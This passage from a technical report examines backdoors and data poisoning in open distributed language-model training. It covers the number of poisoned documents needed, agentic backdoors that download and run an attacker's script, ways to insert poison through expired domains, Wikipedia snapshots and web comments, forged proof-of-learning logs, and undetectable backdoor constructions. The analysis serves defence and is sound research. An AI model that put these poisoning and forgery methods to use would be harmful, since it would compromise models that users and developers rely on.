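Checking the length of each update doesn't reveal the poison, because one poisoned sequence among 5,760 shifts an update by only about 1/76 of its ordinary noise. Taking the median gives no more protection than averaging. If one peer's value for a weight rises by a small amount ε, the median rises by ε only when that peer holds the middle value. Each of the n peers is equally likely to hold it, so the median rises by ε/n on average, as a plain average would. Krum usually discards the poisoned update but occasionally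 adopts it undiluted, so the poison has the same average effect over a long run. Rules with memory look for a peer whose updates keep pushing in one direction, but here the push comes from a different peer almost every time.

A poisoned update also passes a recomputation check, because the validator trains on the same poisoned text. Checking every update instead of a random few would not catch it. In Gauntlet, a peer that trained on poisoned text would also score well, because the text was part of its assigned data.

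### How many documents it takes

The figure of 250 comes from the main experiment of Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Thirty-six of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, and the other 36 received half or double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

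The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeable gibberish.

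With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens but only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. They also found that each poisoned document had less effect when the poison was packed densely into a few batches, perhaps because a model needs enough separate training steps on poisoned text. If so, scattering the documents by hash is close to ideal for the attacker.

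Covenant-72B was more than five times the size of the largest model in this experiment and trained on about four times as much text. Nobody has shown that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant at that scale, or when peers average pseudo-gradients. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) cites work by Subramanyam and others that models the effect of poison as depending on its share of the data, not its absolute amount. Even if the effect did depend on share beyond 13 billion parameters, 0.00016 percent of Covenant-72B's 1.09 trillion tokens would be only about 1,000 documents of the same length.

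### Whether the backdoor reaches the finished product

Souly and colleagues tested these models straight after pretraining, the long first phase on general text. Developers usually then train a model on sample conversations and on people's preferences between answers, which might remove a backdoor. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues tried four attacks on models of up to 7 billion parameters. When 0.1 percent of the pretraining data was poisoned, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after both later stages. The gibberish attack needed only 0.001 percent to persist.

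Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behavior, in which a backdoored agent downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, even long after the model's release. The researchers trained three models with the Qwen3 architecture from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of it poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, adding a stage of reinforcement learning to the two stages above.

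They tried two triggers. One was a row of ten rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a targeted company's computers. The table shows how often the finished agents produced the malicious command, averaged over three training runs.

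| Model size | File path, at least once in 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | Rare marks, at least once in 32 attempts | Rare marks, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of about 92 percent counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. The attack success rate, as usually defined, was 50.9 percent. Hu and colleagues defend the looser count by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker has to succeed only once.

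Trying one request 32 times differs from trying 32 different requests. If every attempt with the rare marks had an independent 1.8 percent chance of success, about 1 − 0.982³² = 44 percent of prompts would have produced the command at least once. Only 10.5 percent did, so the successes were concentrated on a few prompts, and all 32 attempts failed on about nine in ten.

The backdoor was otherwise well hidden. The agents never produced the command on a standard set of harmless requests, and did so in at most 0.06 percent of attempts on the test tasks with the trigger removed. Their scores on ordinary benchmarks matched those of clean models. Testing the models before the later training stages could also have been misleading. In one of the three runs with 4 billion parameters, the file path worked on only 1.3 percent of prompts at that point, even with 32 attempts per prompt, because the base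 model had not yet learned the conversation format in which agents receive requests. After the first clean stage, which taught that format, the file path worked on at least 83.8 percent of prompts in every run.

Hu and colleagues generated about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as in the experiment with 250. When they used only 250, none of the five combinations of model and trigger they tried ever produced the command after the clean stages. With 2,500, the largest model responded to the rare marks at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4 percent of prompts, and in 0.07 percent of single attempts.

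These documents were about 200 tokens each, compared with an average of 1,680 in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, so 2,500 of them contain slightly more poisoned tokens than 250 of the longer ones. A similar amount of poison therefore produced a reliable backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment and almost none in the other study, but their experiment tested a simpler behavior and skipped the later training. The estimates for Covenant-72B based on 250 documents therefore apply best to its published base model. There is little evidence that so few documents would affect the chat version.

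The effect of model size is also uncertain. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to backdoor, while Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that larger models lost more of the poison's effect during later training. Their poison used no trigger and promoted one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. When it made up 0.1 percent of the tokens, base models of all sizes favored the chosen brand about 19 percentage points more often. After clean fine-tuning, the effect was 7.4 points in a model with 65 million parameters and 2.6 points in one with 1.3 billion. Ordinary fine-tuning may correct a general preference more easily than a response to a trigger that never appears in the fine-tuning data.

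### Getting text into a corpus

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways for an outsider to poison a training dataset. The first exploits datasets that are distributed as a list of web addresses, from which each user downloads the content. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and replace what it hosts. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images.

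This attack wouldn't have worked against Covenant-72B, because its organizers distributed the text itself. A run in which every peer fetched live web pages would be vulnerable. Honest peers in such a run would also fail recomputation checks whenever a page changed between two downloads.

The second method uses the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots, the copies from which many datasets take their articles. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit made just before the snapshot stays in the copy. The snapshot process visited articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could estimate when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. About 32 percent of reversions took longer than an hour. Allowing for edits made too early or too late to be captured, they calculated that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of English articles,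 and a median of 8.2 percent in other languages. They didn't test these figures with real edits, and limits on how fast one person can edit would reduce them.

Wikipedia is only a small part of a modern corpus, so Graf and colleagues studied comments on ordinary websites instead. They took pages from Common Crawl, the source of all the text in DCLM and FineWeb, replaced genuine comments with their own text, and put the pages through the tools that built an open corpus called Dolma 3. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is

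P = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first number is the share of pages with comments, the second is the share of inserted comments that survived conversion to plain text, and the third is the share of the remaining pages that passed the quality filters.

To get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, an attacker would have to visit about 190,000 pages and post on the roughly 6,500 that have comments. Posting that many comments is easy to automate. Getting 500,000 poisoned pages in would take about 13 million comments.

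These estimates probably overstate what an attacker could achieve. Fewer than a quarter of the comment pages accepted posts without an account, and Graf and colleagues did not post on real websites, where moderators and spam filters might have intervened. Their comments also averaged only 37.5 words. Nobody has tested whether 250 such comments, each on a page of unrelated text, can plant a backdoor as well as 250 long documents can.

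A run that uses an older corpus is safe from campaigns that began after the crawl, such as Poison Fountain, but not from poisoned text that was already on the web when the crawl took place.

### What a corpus hash can prove

Carlini and colleagues propose addressing the problem of expired domains by publishing a hash of each item along with its address. If the downloaded content has a different hash, the user discards it. The Merkle root described earlier allows the same check on a whole corpus with a single short string.

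A hash shows only that a document has not changed since the maintainers computed the hash. If the document was poisoned before then, it will still pass the check. Carlini and colleagues therefore assume that the maintainers are honest and saw the content before any attack. They have no such starting point for Common Crawl, because no trusted copy of the web exists to compare it with.

The organizers could also introduce poison themselves, or fail to notice that somebody had tampered with their files. A hash of the token files used in Covenant-72B would show that all peers had the same files, but an outsider would have to tokenize the original DCLM text again to check that the files matched it.

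A fixed corpus helps once somebody discovers a poisoned document, because anyone can then search the same text for similar documents and, if the data assignments are public, work out which updates they influenced.

### Filtering, deduplication and source records

A filter has to catch nearly all the poison. If an attacker gets N documents into the raw data and the filter removes a share r of them, N · (1 − r) remain. For N = 10,000, the filter has to remove more than 97.5 percent to leave fewer than 250. Wrongly removing clean text is less of a problem. A filter that mistakenly discarded 1 percent of Covenant-72B's sequences would have removed 5.3 million of them, which organizers could replace with other web text. Organizers can therefore use a strict filter, as long as its mistakes don't fall mainly on rare languages or unusual subjects.

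Gibberish is the easiest poison to filter, since hundreds of random tokens in a row look like nothing else in the corpus. The poison that Hu and colleagues designed is much harder to filter. In their more successful design, the documents state the malicious rule in ordinary prose, for example in a programmer's note that mentions a file path and the command that supposedly goes with it. The other design imitates conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger. A filter could recognize these by their format, and they worked far less well, with a success rate of 3.2 percent for the file path in 32 attempts, compared with 92.7 percent for the prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training replaces an imitated response more easily than something the model has learned as a fact.

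Filters can also look for groups of documents that would push the model in the same direction. *TraceGuard* (2026) does this for captioned images, and it suppressed diverse attacks in tests with 19 configurations. It doesn't require an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. Its stated weaknesses include attackers who adapt to it and false alarms when the data is clean. Success with images is also only weak evidence that the approach would work on web text.

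Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference in the experiment by Graf and colleagues. Their filter compared whole documents, and two pages with the same malicious comment usually differ in everything else. A filter that compared individual paragraphs might do better, but an attacker can have a language model word each comment differently.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of poison. Random characters survived in 1.2 percent of documents, and a nonsense trigger attached to a harmful question survived in 6.7 percent. False claims about brands survived in 65.3 percent, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. Rewriting should therefore help against nonsense triggers, but it would probably help less against a rule stated in prose, unless the paraphrase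 garbled the path or the command.

Records of each document's source and date allow organizers to filter the corpus without recognizing the poison. They could strip comments from pages, give less weight to sites where anyone can post, or flag text that appeared between two crawls. Only 3.4 percent of pages have comments, so removing comments would leave most pages unchanged. Carlini and colleagues estimate that holding each Wikipedia snapshot for a day and applying moderators' corrections before releasing it would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 percent. None of these measures stops an attacker who publishes on their own websites, as the Pravda network does. Organizers could restrict the corpus to sources they trust, but would then lose much of the variety that makes web text useful.

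Hu and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee clean data and that checking an agent's commands before it runs them is more practical. Such checks could stop a malicious download, but they don't protect against a model that gives subtly bad advice.

### When volunteers write the training text

Some reinforcement learning runs have no finished corpus to filter, because the volunteers produce the text during training. *Hail to the Thief* describes a setup in which peers train on one another's answers. An attacker can poison those answers even though the honest peers do all their own computations correctly.

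The runs use a method called GRPO, which collects several answers to the same question and gives each a reward r, such as 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise. It then calculates how much better each answer did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes every token in an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. The method doesn't distinguish the tokens that solved the problem from the others, so a malicious sentence inside a correct answer also becomes more likely.

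Suppose an attacker supplies three of 12 answers, and only those three are correct. The mean is 0.25, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and each poisoned answer gets A = 1.73. If six of the honest answers were also correct, A would be only 0.58. The attack is therefore strongest on questions that the honest models can't yet solve.

The experiments used 1.5-billion-parameter models, a quarter of them malicious, and tested two defenses. In the first, peers reject an answer if any of its tokens falls outside the shared model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. In the second, a separate language model checks each answer, and answers it classifies as malicious get no reward.

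| What the attacker teaches | Effect without a defense | Top-50 check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting an irrelevant phrase | In nearly all honest peers' answers after about 40 rounds | Stops it | Stops it |
| Calculating that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% success | Fails | Works only after about 50 rounds |
| Loading the attacker's software library in programs | Over 50% success | Stops it | Stops it |
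| Writing needlessly long answers | Length more than doubles | Fails | Fails |

The top-50 check does not catch the false sum because "5" is a fairly likely continuation even for an unpoisoned model. None of the four attacks used a secret trigger. The false sum comes closest to a backdoor, since it appears only when a problem requires adding or multiplying 2 and 2.

The judge also made serious mistakes. The 14-billion-parameter version accepted fewer than 4 percent of the poisoned answers in a separate test but rejected about a quarter of the correct honest solutions. A 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 96 percent of the honest solutions, but also 37 percent of the answers with the irrelevant phrase. The attackers did not try to fool the judge, for example by including instructions to it in their answers.

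Withholding the correct answers from volunteers doesn't help, because the attacker can have the model solve each question several times, take the most common result as correct, and build the poisoned answer around it. Reducing the attacker's share of the group helps only if all peers answer the same questions. If each peer chooses its own questions, the attacker writes every answer to some of them. In this setup, the false sum spread almost as well when fewer peers were malicious.

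*Hail to the Thief* proposes a stricter check but doesn't test it. If all peers hold identical weights, use exactly reproducible arithmetic and know the random seed behind each answer, any of them can confirm that the model produced that answer. Assigning the seeds in advance should also stop the long answers, because the attacker got them by generating 80 answers to each question and choosing the longest of those with the highest reward. The check doesn't work in groups where each peer trains a different model, because no other peer has the weights needed to reproduce an answer.

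## Training logs and proof-of-learning

A project may learn of a backdoor only after the run has ended. By then, nobody can check the volunteers' work unless somebody kept a record of it, such as a training log. The log stores checkpoints, data assignments and updates so that other people can replay the run. Most research on training logs has instead aimed to let someone prove that they trained a model.

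### What a proof-of-learning contains

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, had two uses in mind. The owner of a stolen model could show who trained it, and a worker in a distributed run could show that it had done its share correctly. In both cases a prover keeps a log during training and a verifier checks it later. The log contains:

- the model's weights, saved every k steps
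- a list of the training examples used at each step
- a hash of those examples
- settings such as the learning rate and the optimizer

The prover signs the log and publishes it with a timestamp, so a thief can't copy it and claim to have had it first.

The verifier first tests whether the initial weights look like random draws from the distribution the prover named. Without this test, a thief could start the log at the stolen weights and call them a lucky draw. Next, the verifier picks some segments of the log. For each one it loads the weights saved at step t, trains for k steps on the listed examples, and compares its own result W′ with the weights W that the prover saved. The segment passes if

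d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where d is a measure of distance and δ is the tolerance. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) uses essentially this condition to define a valid log, and requires it to hold at every recorded step.

The tolerance δ is needed because different hardware rounds numbers differently. Jia and colleagues wanted δ to be larger than any error an honest replay produces, but smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. This is possible only if the replayed segments are short. When they replayed single steps of an image classifier's training, the error was about 0.1 percent of the distance between two independently trained models. When they replayed all 78,000 steps with the same starting weights and data order, the error was about 96 percent of that distance.

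To save work, the verifier replays only the largest weight changes from each pass through the data. A thief might briefly train a fresh model, then switch to the stolen weights and present the whole log as one training run. The switch changes the weights far more than any real training step, so checking the single largest change in each pass exposes it. In the experiment by Jia and colleagues, a verifier that spent the same effort on random steps would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding the switch.

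### How to forge a log

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed that someone who has only the finished weights can invent a training history for them. The forger needs starting weights that look random but lie close to the finished ones. To get them, the forger draws one random value per weight and arranges the values in the same order of size as the finished weights. If the finished weights are 0.9, −0.4 and 0.2, and the random draws are 0.1, 0.8 and −0.5, the forger starts at 0.8, −0.5 and 0.1. These values pass the statistical test because they are real random draws that have only been rearranged.

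The forger then fills in checkpoints along the straight line from start to finish, spacing them less than δ apart. Finally, the forger alters the training images slightly until they produce almost no gradient. A verifier who trains on these images barely moves from one checkpoint, and so stays within δ of the next. On CIFAR-10, forged logs of about 1,000 to 4,000 steps passed verification and took less time to make than honest training. The altered images looked the same as the originals.

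In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) agreed that forgery was possible but objected that this attack worked only because the forger had chosen the segment length. They argued that the verifier should choose it. Shorter segments with a tighter tolerance stopped the attack, but they then found two simpler attacks.

In the first attack, the forger claims to have used a learning rate close to zero. The verifier's replay then barely changes the model's weights, whatever the data, so the forger doesn't have to alter any images. This attack passed verification even when the verifier replayed every segment. The second attack exploits the fact that verifiers usually check only the largest weight changes. If the verifier checks five per pass through the data, the forger makes five large, genuine training steps and invents the rest.

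Making the tolerance smaller for smaller updates blocked every attack known at the time, but Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop future ones. They concluded that a provably robust check is out of reach until researchers understand neural network training better, and recommended that provers commit to their data in advance. Two years later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed robustness and scaling to large models as unsolved.

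An open run can remove most of the freedom these forgers used. A corpus hash fixes the training text, the organizers set the learning rate, and a shared random number can determine which segments a verifier replays. Inventing a history for the shared model would also be hard because dozens of peers hold a copy of its weights in every round.

Whether proof-of-learning deters forgery also depends on the forger's motive. Jia and colleagues wanted faking a log to take at least as much work as honest training. That would deter a model thief, or a volunteer who wants payment without doing the work. But someone planting a backdoor may be willing to do all the honest training, plus a little extra work to insert the backdoor.

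### Three claims that a log might support

A log might support the claim that somebody did the work, that they used only the stated data, or that the resulting model is harmless, but each claim needs different evidence.

Evidence that a volunteer did the training work is weak evidence of which data they used, because different examples can change the weights in the same way. For instance, a batch of two examples with gradients 1 and 3 has the same average gradient as a batch whose gradients are both 2. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) reports that other researchers have used forged logs to support false claims about the training sets of small networks.

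Even if the other two claims are certain, they don't show that the model is harmless. In the earlier example of 250 poisoned documents among 70 honest peers, every replay would match and every document would be on the list, yet the model could have a backdoor. Better log checking can't change this, because a log's validity depends on weights, examples and an update rule, not on what the model does.

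The argument would hold if the corpus contained no poison and ordinary training on clean text in random order didn't create backdoors. The conclusion would then depend on these two assumptions, which people would have to check by inspecting the text and the model. A log helps because it establishes which text to inspect.

The verifier's tolerance for error weakens the argument further. Suppose a log has 780 segments and the verifier tolerates an error in each of up to 0.8 percent of the distance between two unrelated models, the tolerance Fang and colleagues used in one test. If a cheater deviated by the full amount in the same direction in every segment, the deviations would add up to 6.2 times that distance, and a backdoor can require a much smaller change.

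### Testing which data the trainer used

Choi and colleagues set a harder goal than Jia and colleagues. They aim for a proof of training data that an attacker with any feasible amount of computing power cannot defeat, even if the attacker uses more than honest training requires.

The method derives the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the whole dataset. If the trainer later reports a dataset that differs by even one bit, the hash gives a different order, which won't match the saved checkpoints. The trainer may also add a 32-bit number of their choice, which lets them pick from about 4.3 billion orders. An open run can remove that choice by having the peers draw the number together.

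To test whether the checkpoints match the order, Choi and colleagues use a side effect of training. A model briefly does better on text it has just seen than on similar text that it hasn't. For a document x and weights W, they measure

M(x, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on x

If the trainer used x between two checkpoints, M should jump from the first to the second. Gauntlet's comparison of assigned and random data relies on the same effect, but tests one peer's update instead of a whole segment of training.

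The verifier can also use the size of the jumps to estimate the most data a trainer might have skipped. It finds the range that contains the smallest tenth of the jumps for held-out text, then counts how many of the supposedly used documents have jumps in that range. Skipped documents should behave like held-out ones, so about a tenth of them should fall in the range. If 2 percent of all the listed documents do, the trainer skipped at most about 2/10 = 20 percent of the list.

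Choi and colleagues tested this on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. The test could tell complete segments from ones missing as little as 5 percent of their data. Sampling 1 percent of the documents was enough, so the checks took 1.3 percent as much compute as the training. In the Pythia models, the effect was clearer at 1 billion parameters than at 70 million, and it weakened toward the end of training as the learning rate fell.

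The test can't find text that the trainer secretly added, because the verifier can't measure the loss on text it doesn't have. Replaying a segment can reveal the addition. In one experiment, the extra text made up 5 percent of a segment of about 490 million tokens, and the replayed weights differed clearly from the saved ones. But that was about 25 million tokens, roughly 58 times as many as the 420,000 or so in the 250 documents of Souly and others. Choi and colleagues say that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

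### Repeating only the last layers

*PoTS* introduces Proof-of-Training-Steps, a method that checks individual steps during training. The verifier loads the weights from before a step and repeats the step on the batch the trainer declared, but updates only the last layers. It then compares these layers with the trainer's version and rejects the step if the difference exceeds a threshold, which is based on how much honest repetitions differ from each other.

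Checking gradients for only the last layers takes less work than repeating the whole training step. To train on a batch, the computer runs the text forward through all the layers, then works backward to find the gradients, which takes about twice as long as the forward phase. The verifier can skip most of the backward phase. In the best case, the check took a third as long as the training step.

The experiments covered only fine-tuning, on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. When a tenth of a batch was poisoned, a backdoor that made the model refuse requests worked 16 to 56 percent of the time. For most of the models, that much poisoning was visible from a check of only the final layer, which turns the model's internal signals into predictions of the next token. For the Llama model, it was visible only when half the batch was poisoned or several more layers were checked. *PoTS*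 reports how far the cheater's weights deviated, but not what percentage of attacks were detected. The 90 percent detection rate in the simulation by Seddik and colleagues is therefore more an assumption than a measurement.

The method suits BTARD better than Covenant-72B because a BTARD peer submits one gradient at a time. A single step produces the same last layers whether or not the earlier layers are also updated. Over several steps, the results differ because the trainer's earlier layers change while the verifier's stay fixed. Detection already got worse in tests with up to four steps, and a peer in Covenant-72B took 30. The verifier also needs the same hardware as the trainer. Like other recomputation checks, the method would miss a poisoned document in the shared corpus.

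### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need for tolerances and repeated computation. The trainer attaches a short certificate to the result, and anyone can use it to check that the trainer followed the stated procedure, without seeing the data. A run with a public corpus doesn't need to keep its data secret, so it could use a similar certificate without the zero-knowledge property.

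Producing the certificate is the computationally demanding part. For many such systems, Zhang and colleagues give an amount of work that grows with n · log n, where n is the number of elementary operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight and token. One update in Covenant-72B, with 72 billion weights and 11.8 million tokens, therefore took about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, a number whose base-2 logarithm is about 62. Even if a proof system needed only n · log n operations, certifying 20 minutes of training would take about 21 hours on the same hardware. Real systems need more, because each multiplication of decimal numbers takes many operations to certify.

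Zhang and colleagues called the overhead of cryptographic verification overwhelming in 2021, and Choi and colleagues called such methods impractically slow in 2023. In 2026, Seddik and colleagues still considered it prohibitive to certify every step of a large model's training. Fang and colleagues suggest using cryptography for the parts that require little computation, such as committing to the data, and checking the rest by replaying it.

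A perfect certificate would settle the work claim and the data claim, but not whether the model is harmless.

### What a run with 72 billion parameters would have to keep

With one trainer, the log is a single sequence of checkpoints. In an open run, each peer computes its own update every round, and the updates are then averaged. To replay a round, a verifier needs the shared weights at its start, the random seed that assigned the data, every selected update, and the factor by which the aggregation rescaled each one. Each peer should sign its update, so that it can't deny having sent it and nobody else can send one in its name.

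The table gives estimated storage for a run like Covenant-72B, with about 5,500 rounds and an average of 16.9 selected updates per round. Each compressed update took up about 2 gigabytes.

| What the log keeps | Size |
|---|---|
| The corpus, at four bytes per token | 4 terabytes |
| Every selected update | 183 terabytes |
| The shared weights after every round, at two bytes per weight | 792 terabytes |
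| Each selected peer's private state in every round | 80,000 terabytes |

The third row uses Jia and colleagues' formula, which multiplies the number of checkpoints by the size of the model. An open run can avoid most of this storage. The weights after each round are the previous weights minus the average update, so anyone with the starting weights and all the selected updates can rebuild every checkpoint. Saving the full weights every 100 rounds would shorten the calculation and add only about 8 terabytes. The whole log would then take about 200 terabytes, which fits on ten large hard disks.

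The last row is the main obstacle to verification. The log described so far is enough to rebuild the shared model, but checking whether a peer computed its update honestly also requires the optimizer's running averages and the remainders left over from compression, about 864 gigabytes per peer and round. If the peers saved this state every 100 rounds, it would take up 800 terabytes, and a verifier would have to replay an average of about 50 rounds, or 17 hours of training, to check one update. Starting each round with a clean state would avoid this but, as mentioned earlier, might make training less efficient.

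Someone also has to keep the log for as long as people use the model. The organizers could do it, but they may lose interest or have reason to hide a mistake. Covenant AI left Bittensor a month after announcing its model, and if only one side had held the log, the two might have fought over it. If the 70 known participants had split three copies of the 200 terabytes among themselves, each would have stored about 9 terabytes.

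Keepers can't alter a logged update unnoticed if the project publishes its hash as soon as the update arrives, but they can delete their copies. If a tenth of the keepers are malicious and each update is stored with three keepers chosen at random, the chance that all three are malicious and could delete every copy is about 1 in 1,000.

Pluralis could not publish a log like this without giving up its aim of keeping the complete weights from every participant, because anyone who could replay the Pluralis-8B training run would have them.

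### Tracing a backdoor after release

The training log becomes useful once there is something to search for. For example, a year after release, somebody might find a string of characters that makes the model write faulty code, and could then search the log for that string.

The investigators would first search the corpus for the string, which is quick and may reveal the backdoor's source. If they find it, the data assignments show which peers trained on those documents and in which rounds, though these peers did nothing wrong. If they don't, someone may have planted the backdoor through updates, but the corpus could still be the source because poisoned documents might describe the behavior in different words.

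Next, the investigators would rebuild old checkpoints and try the trigger on each. If the attack success rate rose once and stayed high, a binary search would find the round where it rose in about 13 tests. But backdoors can fade and return, so it would be safer to test every hundredth round and then look more closely around any rise. The investigators should also check rounds before the first visible success, because in the experiment by Biswas and others, the backdoor barely showed for 12 of 24 rounds while the attacker was already active.

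To find the sender, the investigators could apply each update on its own and measure how much it strengthens the backdoor. For a malicious output y, the push from peer i is

Push(i) = log P(y | trigger, θ − βΔᵢ) − log P(y | trigger, θ)

where β is a small test step. This is Gauntlet's loss score with the trigger in the test data, which no validator could have included during the run. One hundred rounds contain about 1,700 updates to test.

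An attacker who spreads an attack over many rounds may add too little bias in any single round to be noticed. Suppose each malicious update adds 0.1, while ordinary updates vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. Over 100 rounds, the attacker's bias adds up to 10 and the standard deviation of the random variation grows to about 5, which is suggestive. After 400 rounds the figures are 40 and 10, which is hard to explain by chance. An attacker who changed names every few rounds would split the bias into amounts too small to stand out.

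A high score does not prove guilt, since an honest peer that received a poisoned document would also have strengthened the backdoor. The investigators would have to repeat the suspect's computation on its assigned data, which requires the peer's private state. If the result matches the update, the fault is in the data, but if it differs by more than hardware can explain, the peer trained on something else.

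Repairing the model is harder than identifying the attacker. If the first bad update came in round 3,000, the project could retrain from the checkpoint before it, without the attacker. Repeating the remaining 2,500 rounds at the original pace would take about 37 days, compared with 81 for the whole run.

Investigators could also add up the logged updates again without the attacker's, which needs no training. In the earlier example with two weights, this would remove the backdoor completely, because the honest updates never depended on the attacker's weight. In a real network, however, honest peers computed every later update from weights that the attacker had already changed, so leaving out the attacker's updates doesn't undo their effect on the honest ones. The result is at best a promising candidate for a clean model, which investigators can test with the known trigger. They should leave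 out everything the attacker sent, in case there are triggers that nobody has found.

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint helps little against corpus poisoning. If hash assignment spreads 250 poisoned documents over 5,500 rounds, the first should appear after about 22 rounds. The last clean checkpoint would then date from less than half a day into the run, and the project would have to repeat almost the entire run with a corrected corpus. A rollback also doesn't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

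### Logs and disruption

A log is more useful against a saboteur, because the damage shows up in the ordinary loss and the organizers can start looking for its source at once. If the loss jumps after a round with 17 updates, they can compute 17 alternative averages, each leaving out one peer. When one of these averages removes the jump, they can continue training from it and lose almost no work. If several peers acted together, the organizers would have to try leaving out groups.

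A training log also makes slow sabotage easier to measure. The Templar-1B validators had time to score only five peers per round, but someone with the log can score every update later and add up the results for each peer. The totals might reveal a participant whose updates consistently helped less than they should have, though not whether the cause was malice or a faulty graphics card.

Jia and colleagues proposed that each worker submit a log of its computation as proof along with its result, so that the model's owner could check the contribution before accepting it. For Covenant-72B, each log would include at least one full copy of the worker's private state, which is far too large to send in every round.

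## What theory says about finding a backdoor in finished weights

A training log helps investigators once they know a trigger, but most users have only the finished weights. They want an audit that either finds a backdoor or rules one out. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models no practical audit can do this. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which it can use to work out how to get any application approved by changing a few digits. It can then sell this service to applicants.

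### What counts as undetectable

The definition compares an honest training procedure with the attacker's. The attacker's procedure returns a model and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn almost any input x into a nearby input x′ for which the model gives the opposite answer. This is more flexible than a fixed trigger phrase because the change can differ for each input.

An auditor examines a model and declares it backdoored or clean. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every auditor who works in polynomial time, the difference

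P(auditor says "backdoored" | attacker's model) − P(auditor says "backdoored" | honest model)

is negligible. Both terms depend on a security parameter n, which is roughly the length of the key. Polynomial time means that the auditor's work grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and negligible means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any such power. An auditor who flags 30 percent of backdoored models would therefore also flag almost exactly 30 percent of clean ones.

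The definition has two main versions. In one, the auditor has query access and can only submit inputs and read the outputs. In the other, the auditor has weight access, which includes the complete network and its training data. Hiding a backdoor from the second auditor is strictly harder, since that auditor can also run every test available to the first (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026). Weight access is the relevant case for Covenant-72B, because anyone can download its weights. Participants in a Pluralis run could at most query the finished model.

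### Hiding a trigger behind a signature

For defenders who can only query the model, Goldwasser and colleagues start with a backdoor triggered by a checksum. The model divides the numbers in its input into n groups and checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative values. If all n results match a secret pattern, the attacker decides the output. A given input matches a randomly chosen pattern with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so for n = 100 random guessing would take about 10³⁰ tries. The attacker can make any input match by flipping at most one sign per group. But anyone who can read the weights can also read the pattern.

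A digital signature solves this problem. Signature schemes have a private key that produces signatures and a public key that checks them, and the attacker puts only the public key into the model. The backdoored model treats each input as a message w, a desired answer y and a possible signature σ:

output = y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and the original model's answer otherwise

The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so an auditor who found such an input would have forged a signature. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), then secure signature schemes do too, and an attacker can plant this backdoor in any model.

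Reading the weights doesn't help an auditor find a trigger, because the public key doesn't reveal the private key needed to make one. But it may well show that the model checks signatures. Such checks serve no purpose in a model without a backdoor, so the auditor might still discover that the backdoor exists.

### Hiding a trigger in random numbers

To hide a backdoor from an auditor who has the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues used random Fourier features, a method that trains only the last layer of a small network:

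h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

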